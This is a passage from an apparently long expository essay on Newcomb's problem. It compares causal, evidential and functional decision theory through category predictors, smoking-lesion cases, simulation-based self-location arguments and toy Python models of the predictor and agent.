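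Suppose that 80 people out of 100 are in category A and 20 are in category B, and that 4 of the people in A and 11 of the people in B would one-box. If the predictor goes with the majority in each category, it predicts two-boxing for A and one-boxing for B. It is then right about 11 of the 15 one-boxers (73%) and 76 of the 85 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so he has it predict one-boxing for everyone in B and for about 14% of A, picked at random. It is then right about 77% of each, the highest equal accuracy possible with these two categories.

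Finding out the rates is harder. People often choose differently with real money in front of them than they say they would. So the predictor has to use faked evidence of its accuracy to convince a sample of people that they face the real problem, and then watch what they choose. If their choices don't allow the accuracy it claimed, it tries a lower figure on new people until they do, and from then on it can tell participants the truth.

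The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran something like the first stage in 1992. They told 40 people that a program developed at MIT had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took only the second box had found points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed. Of the participants, 65% took one box, though the stakes were only about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. But even 60% accuracy would be far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT start to disagree.

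A category predictor poses a Newcomb problem only for people who can't work out what it predicted. In the example, if you know the rule and that you are in B, you know that the box is full whichever act you choose, so even EDT tells you to take both. Neal finds this flaw in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty and that taking both is the only way to leave with anything, although the story seems to make fun of her.

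If the predictor's categories depend on something like brain volume, you probably don't know which one you are in. Neal shows that your probability that the predictor is right about you can then equal its overall accuracy, even if you know the rates and the rule. Private knowledge is a bigger threat to this result, since you might think of an unusual argument while deciding and conclude that you are no longer typical. He thinks the predictor can reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret, but doesn't claim that secrecy can remove it.

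### From the smoking lesion to two boxes

Neal argues that you should take both boxes against a category predictor, starting from a case on which, as far as he knows, everybody agrees. A lesion tends to cause both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking itself does no harm, and Susan would enjoy it, so she should smoke. Defenders of EDT accept this, usually by the tickle defense. Susan notices her desire before she decides and can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

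The defense fails if everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, but people with the lesion tend to follow a decision rule that tells them to smoke. Susan then has no special desire to notice, so she gets evidence about whether she has the lesion only when she decides, and EDT seems to tell her not to smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He compares her to someone who notices that people who behave rationally, by that person's own standards, get cancer more often. It would be odd for this person to try to avoid cancer by behaving irrationally.

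Arif Ahmed calls the idea of such a lesion absurd. He argues that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do, so the lesion can't be causing them to smoke by influencing which theory they follow. Neal grants this for Ahmed's case, but says one can just as easily imagine that everyone has heard of the correlation.

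Neal next considers an impersonal problem, with one prediction for everybody. If the participants are adults in Toronto, your choice is evidence of what most Torontonians do, and so of what is in the box. Your choice might match theirs because of the climate, genes that many families share, or a book that you and others bought in the same shop. You can't list all the possibilities, but Neal says you don't need to, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 under each of them. He says the same about the category predictor, where there are even more possible causes. He thinks some people one-box because they can't picture the causes, whereas with a lesion there are only two cases to picture.

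Ahmed resists this step in his reply to John Pollock. Pollock imagined that a gene explains the predictor's success and that you can take a test for it after the prediction. Once you know your gene, you know roughly what is in the box, and Pollock takes it as uncontroversial that you should then take both boxes. He concludes that you should take both without the test too. Ahmed answers that these are different problems, because your act is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not after it. Assuming that this makes no difference would beg the question against EDT.

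That seems right, but it has the odd consequence that a follower of EDT should sometimes refuse the test even when it is free. Suppose that half the population has each version of the gene, that the gene settles the prediction, and that asking for the test tells you nothing about your gene. If you take the test and then both boxes, you get $501,000 on average. If you skip the test and take one box, your expected payoff under EDT is $800,000 when the predictor is right 80% of the time. A causal decision theorist has no use for the test either, but doesn't mind taking it.

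This argument works less well against FDT. A follower of FDT already agrees that Susan should smoke, because no decision causes the lesion. But the majority in Toronto results from people's decisions. If most Torontonians reason as you do, then according to FDT their choices depend on the same function as yours, and so do the contents of the box. Someone can therefore accept Neal's verdict on both lesions and still reject his verdict on the impersonal problem.

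### Whether a small change of method should flip the answer

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) uses similar predictors to argue against FDT. In one example, Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only which you are. In another, the predictor paints the transparent box green because it knows that green is your favourite colour and that you will struggle to leave the box behind. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's accurate predictor, these predictors contain no representation of your decision procedure. If FDT treats their predictions as mere correlations, it will two-box in the great majority of Newcomb problems. MacAskill finds this embarrassing for FDT because the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory and never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

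The AI researcher Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. They have some reason to, because they already reject the idea that every correlation matters, based on cases like the chewing gum, and so have to care how a correlation arises.

MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice will change abruptly for no good reason. In his example, a physical process S makes people tend to one-box and also, by a separate route, puts money in their boxes. FDT says to take both boxes. Suppose the second route instead runs through someone who looks at S, sees that a person will one-box, and puts the money in. FDT presumably now says to take one box because there is a predictor, although only one link in the chain has changed. S could also be made slightly more complicated at each step until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, a tiny physical change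 must then switch FDT's advice.

A defender of FDT can answer that the person in the chain is a predictor in the relevant sense only if they work out what you would decide. If the person only looks S up in a list and follows instructions, a machine could do the same, and you should still take both boxes.

CDT's advice can also jump. Suppose there is a probability x that the box gets filled after you choose, according to what you chose, and otherwise it was filled beforehand without regard to your choice. One-boxing causes a gain of $999,000 in the former case and a loss of $1,000 in the latter, so CDT values one-boxing more by

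999,000x − 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x − 1,000

This is positive when x is above 0.001. A tiny change in x around that point flips CDT's advice, but this matters little because the two options are almost equally good there. The same formula works for FDT if x is your probability that the prediction depends on your decision function. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Treutlein similarly argues that the correlation between agents' choices varies smoothly with your beliefs about the other agents' algorithms, although any two fully specified algorithms are either identical or not.

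This also changes FDT's recommendation in the case of the Scots. The predictor's table records the choices of past Scots, some of whom may have reasoned as you do. FDT recommends taking one box if you think there is more than a one in a thousand chance that enough of them did for the prediction to depend on your decision function. But it isn't clear that you should think so. Treutlein could imagine concluding that humans never correlate with anything, in which case x would be zero for the Scots and FDT would agree with CDT.

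The formula helps when you are uncertain about the method. It doesn't help with MacAskill's sequence if you know every detail of S at every step, because x then goes straight from 0 to 1. CDT's recommendation can jump in the same way, for instance depending on whether you know the box gets filled just before or just after you choose. But people broadly agree about what it means for your act to affect a box, and FDT needs an equally clear account of what it means for a process to depend on your decision function.

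### Which function a process computes

MacAskill doubts that any account can say when two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The minus sign may mean the same thing there as here, in which case the calculator works out the sum and then outputs its negative. Or people there may use the sign to mark positive numbers, in which case the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours with different notation. He thinks nothing about the two machines settles which description is right. If so, nothing settles whether a predictor that simulated you ran your algorithm, and functional decision theory gives no definite advice even in that case.

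The best reply is that FDT doesn't need the two algorithms to be the same. Yudkowsky and Soares ask only whether they depend on a common function. Whatever its minus sign means, the foreign calculator would display something else if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, so its display depends on the same sum as ours. Similarly, the meaning of a predictor's internal symbols doesn't matter as long as the predictor puts the money in the box when you would one-box and leaves it out when you wouldn't.

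MacAskill expects his problem to return for any account of dependence. On most theories of physical computation, a process computes a function if its states map onto the steps of the computation, and with enough freedom in the mapping, almost any process computes almost any function. Part of the US economy might happen to match your decision function, and you would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with your choice. A defender could exclude this case with the rule Yudkowsky offered Drescher, that two processes vary together only if you can tell that they match before you know what they return. The economy would fail this test because nobody could find the mapping without first working out both sides separately. But Yudkowsky offered the rule only tentatively, and in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT, accept that a complete statement of the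 theory needs substantial accounts of how to suppose a logical falsehood and of when two algorithms count as similar.

This problem is much smaller for programs. In the two-call program, both calls name the same function, and for separate copies the agent can look for a proof that the two functions agree. A brain has no function names or source text. Anyone who replaces the Being with a call to `agent()` also assumes that a person has one definite decision function and that the Being's method depends on it.

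Even if everyone agreed on the function, FDT would have to suppose that it returns something it doesn't. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says there are no good models for supposing a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT worked like that, supposing that it recommended two-boxing would imply both that the box was empty and that it held a million. FDT therefore has to block some inferences and keep others. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also treats this as one of the theory's main challenges.

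Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". This supposition could easily be true or false, so it involves no impossibility. It also seems to be enough for the two-call program, where the predictor would have run whatever kind of agent you are. But FDT supposes something about everyone who follows FDT, and Schwarz gives a case where this matters. Having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist in misery than not exist at all. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT tells you to have the child. Your father predicted nothing about you, and the two choices are linked only because the same theory guided both. A defender of FDT can question whether the two choices were really the same problem, but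 that again requires a theory of similarity.

### Spohn's earlier decision

Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades before he changed his mind. He keeps CDT but changes the causal graph. In the usual graph, the act and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, and no arrow connects the two. Spohn adds a separate node for the decision, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act.

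Ellery Eells had already separated the decision from the act in his argument for two-boxing. In his causal graph, some unknown factor causes both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Spohn removes the unknown factor and lets the decision cause both the prediction and the act. Deciding to one-box then causes the predictor to fill the box, without any influence backwards in time, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends one-boxing.

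To make this plausible, Spohn uses the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. She has a device that reads intentions, and she pays whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, so you can't sincerely intend to. If you decide before midnight to drink and don't reconsider, that decision causes both the payment and the drinking, and Spohn thinks it is rational.

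In code, Spohn's graph is close to `world_once()`, where a single call supplies both the prediction and the act. CDT one-boxes in both. But in Newcomb's problem, the chooser usually hears about the boxes only after the predictor has made its prediction. Spohn relies on his claim that you were already committed to a choice and that deliberating only reveals it, just as being asked whether there are polar bears in Africa reveals a belief you already had. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

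Neal objects that people do reconsider a view and reach a different one. If thinking in front of the boxes can change your mind, you have made two decisions. The earlier one influenced the prediction and the later one causes the act, so CDT evaluates the later one with the box's contents held fixed and recommends taking both boxes. Spohn's graph is right only for people whose later deliberation never overturns the earlier commitment. The two-call program doesn't represent such a person either, because it makes no decision before the first call. It runs the whole deliberation twice, and the results agree because the code is deterministic.

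### Whether near-perfect prediction of a person needs a simulation

A defender of the program could argue that the method hardly matters, because nobody could predict people almost perfectly without running something like their code. Neal accepts much of this. Statistical prediction generalizes from similar people, and nobody is similar to you once your brain is described in enough detail. Your choice might depend on whether a certain memory surfaces while you think, or whether your pencil breaks during a calculation. He concludes that a predictor with an accuracy such as 99.99% would have to simulate your thoughts in detail, along with the room you are sitting in.

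Scott Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete". The joke comes from complexity theory, in which a problem is complete for a class if solving it would let you solve every other problem in the class. On Aaronson's view, a machine that could reliably predict this one choice of yours would need enough information to predict the rest of your behavior.

No one has shown that a simulation of this kind is possible. Quantum physics rules out copying an arbitrary physical state exactly, so the predictor couldn't duplicate you in every detail. Neal thinks that a copy of the coarser features of a brain might often be enough, but that for some people the copy would have a significant chance of choosing differently. So the two calls in `world()` probably can't be guaranteed to agree for a human. A predictor could get perfect agreement for an AI on an ordinary digital computer by copying it and running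 it in the same artificial surroundings, but Neal regards that as a separate problem.

The claim that accuracy requires simulation is also questionable. In cousin_it's thread, one commenter felt strongly that any scan detailed enough to predict you would be a simulation of you. Another replied by predicting that the first would not do something drastic in the next 24 hours, and asked whether that counted as simulating him. It doesn't, and the prediction was safe because hardly anyone does such a thing on a given day. Someone else pointed out that a scanner could link brain signals to choices by trial and error, even if no one understood why they go together.

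Many people's opinions about Newcomb's problem may be almost as easy to predict. Suppose that 99 people out of 100 have a settled view that they have written about online, and the remaining one wavers. A predictor that reads what people have written, and tosses a coin for anyone who wavers, is right 99.5% of the time. It would reach 99.99% only if no more than 2 people in 10,000 wavered. That is unlikely for a group that includes people who think carefully, as Neal requires, so his conclusion is reasonable at 99.99%. It is much less well supported at 99%, the figure in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

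But the average accuracy may not apply to you. If you are still unsure in front of the boxes, you have some evidence that you are the one who wavers, and the predictor can only guess at random about you. That would violate Neal's requirement that nothing you know should affect the predictor's expected accuracy. An accurate simulation avoids this problem because it wavers when you do. So a predictor that stays reliable about people while they are seriously deliberating probably has to represent their deliberation in some detail, and the two-call program is a fair model of the causes for those people. `world_category()` is a better model for a predictor that succeeds mainly because most people never reconsider.

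A real chooser would have to guess which of these they faced, and even a small probability could justify one-boxing, because it risks only $1,000. FDT recommends one box if you think there is more than one chance in a thousand that the prediction depends on your decision function. CDT does too if you think there is more than one chance in a thousand that your act affects the contents, by trickery or otherwise. In cousin_it's thread, Crowley thought that if we met a being that behaved like Omega, we would in practice conclude that trickery was involved, and he recommended one-boxing for that reason. Neal excludes this by requiring participants to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken about the setup. An agent that trusts the text of `world()` also has to rule out trickery, because the text shows that the second call can't affect the box.

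## Whether the agent could be the simulation

An agent that reads `world()` can also see that it runs twice and that the answer from the first call determines whether the million goes in the box. But `agent()` takes no input, so nothing during a run indicates which run it is. If the agent might be in the first call, its choice might put the million in the box, and that is a reason under CDT to take one box.

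### How the idea arose

Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a predictor that can do this as well as you can is running another copy of you. In his example, a chooser remembers a camp counsellor who scolded him for hiding candy bars, counts the 27 letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor that reliably gets such choices right has to reproduce the memory and the counting too. You can't tell whether you are the person at the boxes or the copy inside the predictor, even by pinching yourself, because the copy does the same. Aaronson concluded that you should take one box, and he liked that this let him collect the million while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past.

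In the comments, Robin Hanson called the problem a standard case of time inconsistency, because the best disposition to have before the prediction differs from the best act after it. Aaronson agreed, and said the problem is strange because it makes those two moments identical. Another commenter, Wolfgang, wrote that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it, and you should then take both boxes. Aaronson took this as a joke, but it shows a limit of Aaronson's argument, which needs a predictor that has to run you.

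Neal made a similar argument in a 2006 paper on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about your own place in the world. In his 2026 paper, he finds it strange that several writers described the predictor as simulating the chooser without noticing that the chooser might then be the simulation. His example is David Lewis, who imagined a replica facing a replica of his predicament and still took the thousand.

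*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student who reached the idea independently, describes a predictor that scans agent A and runs a copy, B, through a simulated version of the problem. The predictor fills the box or leaves it empty depending on B's choice, then presents the boxes to A, who chooses. Only B's choice influences what is in the box, so no influence runs backwards in time.

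One commenter objected that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The reply was that you can treat A and B as two people making two decisions. The only unusual part is that you don't know which of them you are, and milder ignorance of this kind is ordinary. For example, you might know that you descend from a famous person but not whether you are their grandchild or great-grandchild.

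### What CDT recommends at each credence

`change_act` overwrites the second call. If you are the first call, the corresponding edit overwrites that one and leaves the second alone:

```
def change_prediction(act):
    prediction = act
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent()
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return opaque_box + extra
```

Here "one" gives 1,000,000 more than "both", whatever the second call returns. In `change_act`, "one" gives 1,000 less than "both", whatever the first call returned. Write c for your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the first call. CDT then values one-boxing above two-boxing by

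1,000,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 1,001,000c − 1,000

At c = 1/2, taking one box is better by $499,500 in expectation. Neal gets this figure, and so do Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* Taking one box is better whenever c is above 1/1001. Someone who is 99.8% sure of being the real chooser should therefore still take one box, which is better by $1,002.

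The payoffs to the real person show what has happened to the dominance argument:

| | You are the second call, box full | You are the second call, box empty | You are the first call, second call one-boxes | You are the first call, second call two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You return "one" | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You return "both" | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

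One-boxing pays $1,000,000 more if you are the first call, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more if you are the second, so neither act dominates. Neal averages over the two positions. If the other call returns "one", you get $1,000,000 on average by returning "one" and $500,500 by returning "both". If it returns "both", you get $500,500 on average by returning "one" and $1,000 by returning "both". One-boxing therefore dominates when the payoffs are averaged.

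EDT also favors one-boxing, by $999,000 × R in Neal's calculation, where R is the probability that the two choices match. For a nearly perfect simulation, this is about twice CDT's figure of $499,500, because CDT counts only what your own act causes, while EDT also treats your act as evidence about the other choice. If both of you one-box instead of two-boxing, the total gain is 2 × $499,500 = $999,000. At R = 0.5, your choice is no evidence about the other, and the two theories give the same figure.

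### How this differs from FDT

FDT also recommends taking one box here, but for a different reason. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who might be a simulation influences either its physical act or the prediction, but not both. Under FDT and related theories, the agent influences both at once. In code, FDT uses `change_function`, while the self-location argument uses `change_prediction` and `change_act` and weights the results by how likely the agent is to be in each position.

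FDT and CDT give different advice when you are certain that you are not the simulation. Against the predictor that proves what `agent()` returns without running it, FDT still recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because there is no earlier run that you might be, so c = 0.

### Whether the predictor contains anything you could be

The argument works only if you could be the simulation the predictor runs. Neal therefore assumes a physicalist and functionalist view of consciousness, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious. If the simulation were a "zombie", which behaves like you but experiences nothing, your experiences would show that you weren't the simulation. Neal would treat that predictor like a category predictor and take both boxes.

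If the agent is a program, CDT may not need to settle whether anything is conscious to give it a credence c that it is the simulation. The first and second calls run the same steps on the same data, so if the agent sets c by reading `world()` and counting the calls to itself, it gets the same c both times.

But Neal warns that AI participants raise problems about counting conscious beings that don't come up for people. Suppose that two computers run the same AI in identical artificial surroundings. If that makes two conscious beings, it isn't clear whether a single computer that does every operation twice, to catch hardware errors, also contains two. If it makes only one, we have to decide whether a barely visible difference in colour would make it two. Neal leaves this open, and doubts that the right choice for an AI is obviously the right choice for a human.

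A predictor could also predict the agent's choice without running its deliberation. Suppose `agent()` deliberates for a thousand lines, but its last line returns "one" whatever the deliberation concluded. A predictor that reads only the last line knows the choice. The deliberation then happens only once, so an agent that is deliberating is facing the real boxes.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates you. Their possible justification is that whether you identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions, and a prediction that always matches your act behaves as you do. A causal decision theorist can reject this step, because a slip of paper with "one" written on it also matches a one-boxer's act, and nobody identifies with the slip. Aaronson answered a similar objection from Wolfgang, that prediction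 might not require complete emulation, by defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. Under that definition prediction does require complete emulation, but this doesn't show that the predictor contains anyone who is wondering which box to take.

### What the simulation knows

The simulation must also be unable to tell that it is a simulation, and here the predictor's own accuracy is at stake. Suppose that `world()` passes each call a label for its position, and that the agent uses it:

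```
def agent(position):
    return "one" if position == "first" else "both"
```

The first call returns "one", so the predictor fills the box. The second call returns "both", and the agent receives $1,001,000. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with an example in which there is writing on the wall of the simulated room. To predict agents like this one correctly, a predictor has to keep them from knowing whether they are in the simulation.

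Some people object that the predictor would then be lying. In the usual story, it tells you that it has already filled the box or left it empty, and you believe it because it is completely trustworthy. But when it tells the simulation this, it is false. The predictor could instead say "Either I am simulating you, or I have already made my prediction", which is true both times. This could change the problem in another way, because someone who learns that they may be a simulation might care more about being switched off afterwards than about the boxes.

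In the program version, the agent has only the text of `world()`, which is equally true during both calls. Nozick's chooser, by contrast, knows from the rules that the box is already full or empty. This doesn't rule out that the chooser is the simulation, though a two-boxer might say it does. The simulation has the same information and would wrongly conclude that it wasn't the simulation.

Neal thinks this doubt may violate his condition (j) for a genuine Newcomb problem, that participants are confident they know the whole setup. If you might be the simulation, you can't be confident that the predictor filled the real box before you decide. On a strict reading, Neal says, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, because he thinks such accuracy requires simulating your thoughts. If the scenario does count, he says you should take one box. He also sets aside the worry,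 which he admits would be serious in practice, that if someone can simulate you this well, there may be no real participant and no real money anywhere. The text of `world()` guarantees a second call, so an agent that trusts it doesn't have this worry.

### When you can see the million

The self-location argument carries over to the version in which both boxes are transparent. To find out by running you whether you would take the large box alone on seeing it full, the predictor has to show the simulation a full box:

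```
def world_transparent():
    prediction = agent("full")
    large_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    choice = agent("full" if large_box else "empty")
    extra = 1000 if choice == "both" else 0
    return large_box + extra
```

An agent that sees an empty box must be the second call, because the first is never shown one. It should take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

If you see a full box, your credence c that you are the simulation depends on what you expect yourself to do. If you expect to take only the large box, both calls see a full box and c is 1/2. One-boxing is then better by $499,000, slightly less than before, because if the first call returned "both", the second would see an empty box and collect the $1,000.

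If you expect to take both boxes, the predictor will leave the real box empty, and only the simulation will see $1,000,000. So if you see the money, you should conclude that you are the simulation, that the money isn't there, and that returning "one" would put $1,000,000 in the real box. Schwarz argued for two-boxing on the grounds that it guarantees you $1,000 more, but this is true only if you know that you are looking at real boxes.

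### Whose money the simulation cares about

These calculations all count the real person's money as your payoff, whether you are the simulation or the real person. Neal considers a simulation that doesn't care about the real participant and that expects the predictor to end it soon after it chooses. Such a simulation has no stake in the outcome, so if you might be one, you should decide as though you were real. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as usual.

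Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care about the real person, since their thoughts are nearly identical and the simulation never knows that it isn't the real person. He also doubts that it makes sense to care about "me" and not about people who closely resemble me. Who I am changes from minute to minute, so if I cared only about "me", I would have no reason to care about my future self. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* lists the simulation's concern for its real counterpart as an assumption and a possible point of failure.

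Aaronson treats the possibility that you are the simulation as part of the problem. An anonymous commenter argued that nobody in a simulated world can commit to anything, since whoever runs it can wait for your choice and then decide what the boxes hold. Aaronson answered that your goal is, by assumption, to maximize the earnings of the "you" in the real world. He reasoned that the real boxes obey ordinary physical laws, so you should treat the simulated boxes as if they do too.

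CDT can recommend one box even if the simulation cares only a little about the real person's money. Suppose that, as the simulation, you value each of the real person's dollars at a fraction w of what it would be worth to you if you were real. At c = 1/2, CDT recommends one box if 500,000w > 500, or w > 0.001. For an agent built to maximize what `world()` returns, w is 1, because both calls to the agent contribute to the same total and neither is paid separately.

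Carlsmith doesn't think this rescues CDT. A purely selfish person isn't making a mistake about decisions, and decision theorists don't usually criticize what people want. If CDT recommends one-boxing only to people who care about their other instances, it still gives everyone else what he considers the wrong advice.

Carlsmith's main example is a pair of software twins. The authorities copy a deterministic AI, place the two copies far apart, and give them exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. They will certainly do the same thing, so both end up with $1,000,000 or both with $1,000. Under CDT, each copy should take the $1,000. Being unsure which copy you are doesn't change this, because whichever one you are, sending the million costs you $1,000 and the million goes to the other copy. He thinks it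 would be crazy to take the $1,000.

Cooper and colleagues also discuss twins, but theirs are selfish in a different way. They ask whether one twin, Dorothea, could have some credence in being "somehow instantiated by" the other, Theodora. In their calculations, she still wants the best outcome for Dorothea even when her choice determines what Theodora does. If Carlsmith's copies were selfish in this way, copy A could think it 50% likely that it was determining B's choice, which could send A $1,000,000. CDT would then favour sending the money by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

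But Carlsmith's copies each care about whoever they turn out to be. If A turns out to be B, it wants B to have the money. So self-locating doubt helps CDT with selfish people only if they care about a particular person, rather than whoever they turn out to be.

### How to divide your credence

With `world()`, a credence of one half in each call is natural, since both calls always happen. How to divide your credence is less obvious when the predictor sometimes doesn't run you. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the box with 50% probability. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if you one-box, so overall it is right 75% of the time. Before the toss, you would want to be a one-boxer, because one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000.

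When you are choosing, your position resembles Sleeping Beauty's. In that puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once. On tails they wake her twice, and at the second waking she can't remember the first. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, *halfers* give heads a credence of 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. *Thirders* give heads 1/3, because only a third of the expected wakings follow heads. Here a halfer gives the tails world a credence of 1/2 and splits it equally between the simulation and the real chooser, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three positions a credence of 1/3, so the credence in being the simulation is 1/3.

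CDT recommends one-boxing under both rules, with an advantage of $249,250 at c = 1/4 and about $332,667 at c = 1/3. With other prizes, the rules can lead to different choices. If the transparent box held $400,000, one-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff in advance, at $750,000 against $650,000. CDT would recommend one-boxing at c = 1/3, since 333,333 − 266,667 is positive, but two-boxing at c = 1/4, since 250,000 − 300,000 is negative. Thirding matches the advance plan at any size of the smaller prize, because both recommend one-boxing exactly when the smaller prize is less than half the larger one.

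This agreement follows from a general result. Suppose an agent faces the same choice more than once without knowing which occasion it is, and call the probability with which it takes each act its *policy*. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that CDT always endorses the policy that is best in advance, provided the agent assigns its credence by a general form of thirding. CDT endorses a policy if, when the agent expects to follow it, no act looks better than the ones the policy tells it to take.

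### Which predictors you can replace with simulations

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this extends to predictors that don't run exact copies. F(p) is the probability that the box is full if your policy is to one-box with probability p. For the two-call program, F(p) = p, and for the coin-flipping predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. They then ask whether a predictor that runs you a fixed number of times, independently, and applies some rule to the results could give the same F.

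Let p be your probability of one-boxing. You can model a predictor as running simulations of you exactly when you can write both the chance of a full box and the chance of an empty one as polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. The coin-flipping predictor meets this condition, because the chance of a full box is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) and the chance of an empty one is 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p). A predictor could therefore run you every time, then fill the box with probability 0.75 if you one-boxed and 0.25 if you didn't. In this model your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2 instead of 1/3, but your choice in the simulation changes the chance of a full box by only 50 percentage points. CDT still recommends one box exactly when the smaller prize is under half the larger one. Cooper and colleagues prove that the policies CDT endorses never depend on which simulation model you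 choose.

F(p) = 4p(1 − p) is an example that fails. The chance of a full box has no negative coefficient, but the chance of an empty one is p² − 2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², and no rewriting removes the minus sign. This predictor always fills the box for an agent that tosses a fair coin and never fills it for one that always makes the same choice. If the predictor worked by running the agent N times, an agent with p = 0 would give "both" on every run. That agent must find the box empty, so the rule must leave it empty after N results of "both". But an agent that tosses a fair coin also gives N results of "both" with probability 1/2^N, so the predictor can't always fill the box for it.

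For other predictors, a simulation model can approximate the real problem as closely as you like. The predictor runs you many times, notes how often you one-box, and applies F to that frequency. If F is continuous (has no sudden jumps), the approximation improves for all policies at once as the number of runs grows, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. If F also has a well-defined slope everywhere, you can avoid simulations by weighting each thing that depends on your policy by how strongly it responds to a small change in that policy. Cooper and colleagues call this Generalised Generalised Thirding, and under it CDT always endorses the policy that is best in advance.

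Continuity matters because the probability of any particular set of results from a fixed number of runs changes smoothly with p. A predictor that behaves one way at p = 0.999 and completely differently at p = 1 must have learned p by some other means, such as reading it in the agent's code. Cooper and colleagues prove that when F can be discontinuous, there are problems whose best policy CDT won't endorse under any reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs. A reasonable rule, in their sense, has you give some credence to being an exact copy of yourself whenever one might exist, think that your act there makes the copy more likely to do the same, and give no credence to positions that can't occur.

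Nozick's Being leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to randomize, so F jumps from 0 for any p strictly between 0 and 1 to 1 at p = 1. The general guarantee doesn't cover this case. A predictor can approximate the rule by running the chooser N times and filling the box only if every run gives "one", and CDT does endorse always one-boxing against that predictor. But no finite N gives a close approximation for every p, because a chooser whose p is close enough to 1 will still often find the box full.

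### Running the agent three times

CDT may endorse worse policies as well as the best one. Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. Suppose you and all three simulations independently one-box with probability p. The box is then full with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real person's expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it is about eight cents more than from always one-boxing. Neal takes even this small gain to refute the idea that you and your simulations are a single person who necessarily makes one choice. But a follower of FDT could choose p itself as the function's output, and would pick the same p.

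CDT can reach this policy too. You are a simulation with credence 3/4, and as a simulation your choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better by

0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 0.25 × 1,000

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, so someone who expects to follow that policy has no reason to change it. But it is −250 at p = 0. Someone who expects to two-box every time thinks one changed vote would not change the majority, so CDT endorses two-boxing too, and they leave with $1,000. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples with the twins, CDT endorses both the best policy and the one with the lowest expected payoff.

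If the agent is deterministic, its three runs always agree, so changing one of them never changes the majority, even when all of them return "one". CDT then prefers both boxes by $250 whatever the agent expects, while EDT and FDT still take one. There is little point in running a deterministic agent three times, as Neal notes, but a cautious predictor might do it to guard against hardware errors. CDT and EDT would then disagree again, even though the agent thinks it is probably a simulation. Cooper and colleagues let their agents randomize partly because their version of CDT works badly otherwise. They also assume that separate runs randomize independently, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

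### Whether the case still separates CDT from EDT

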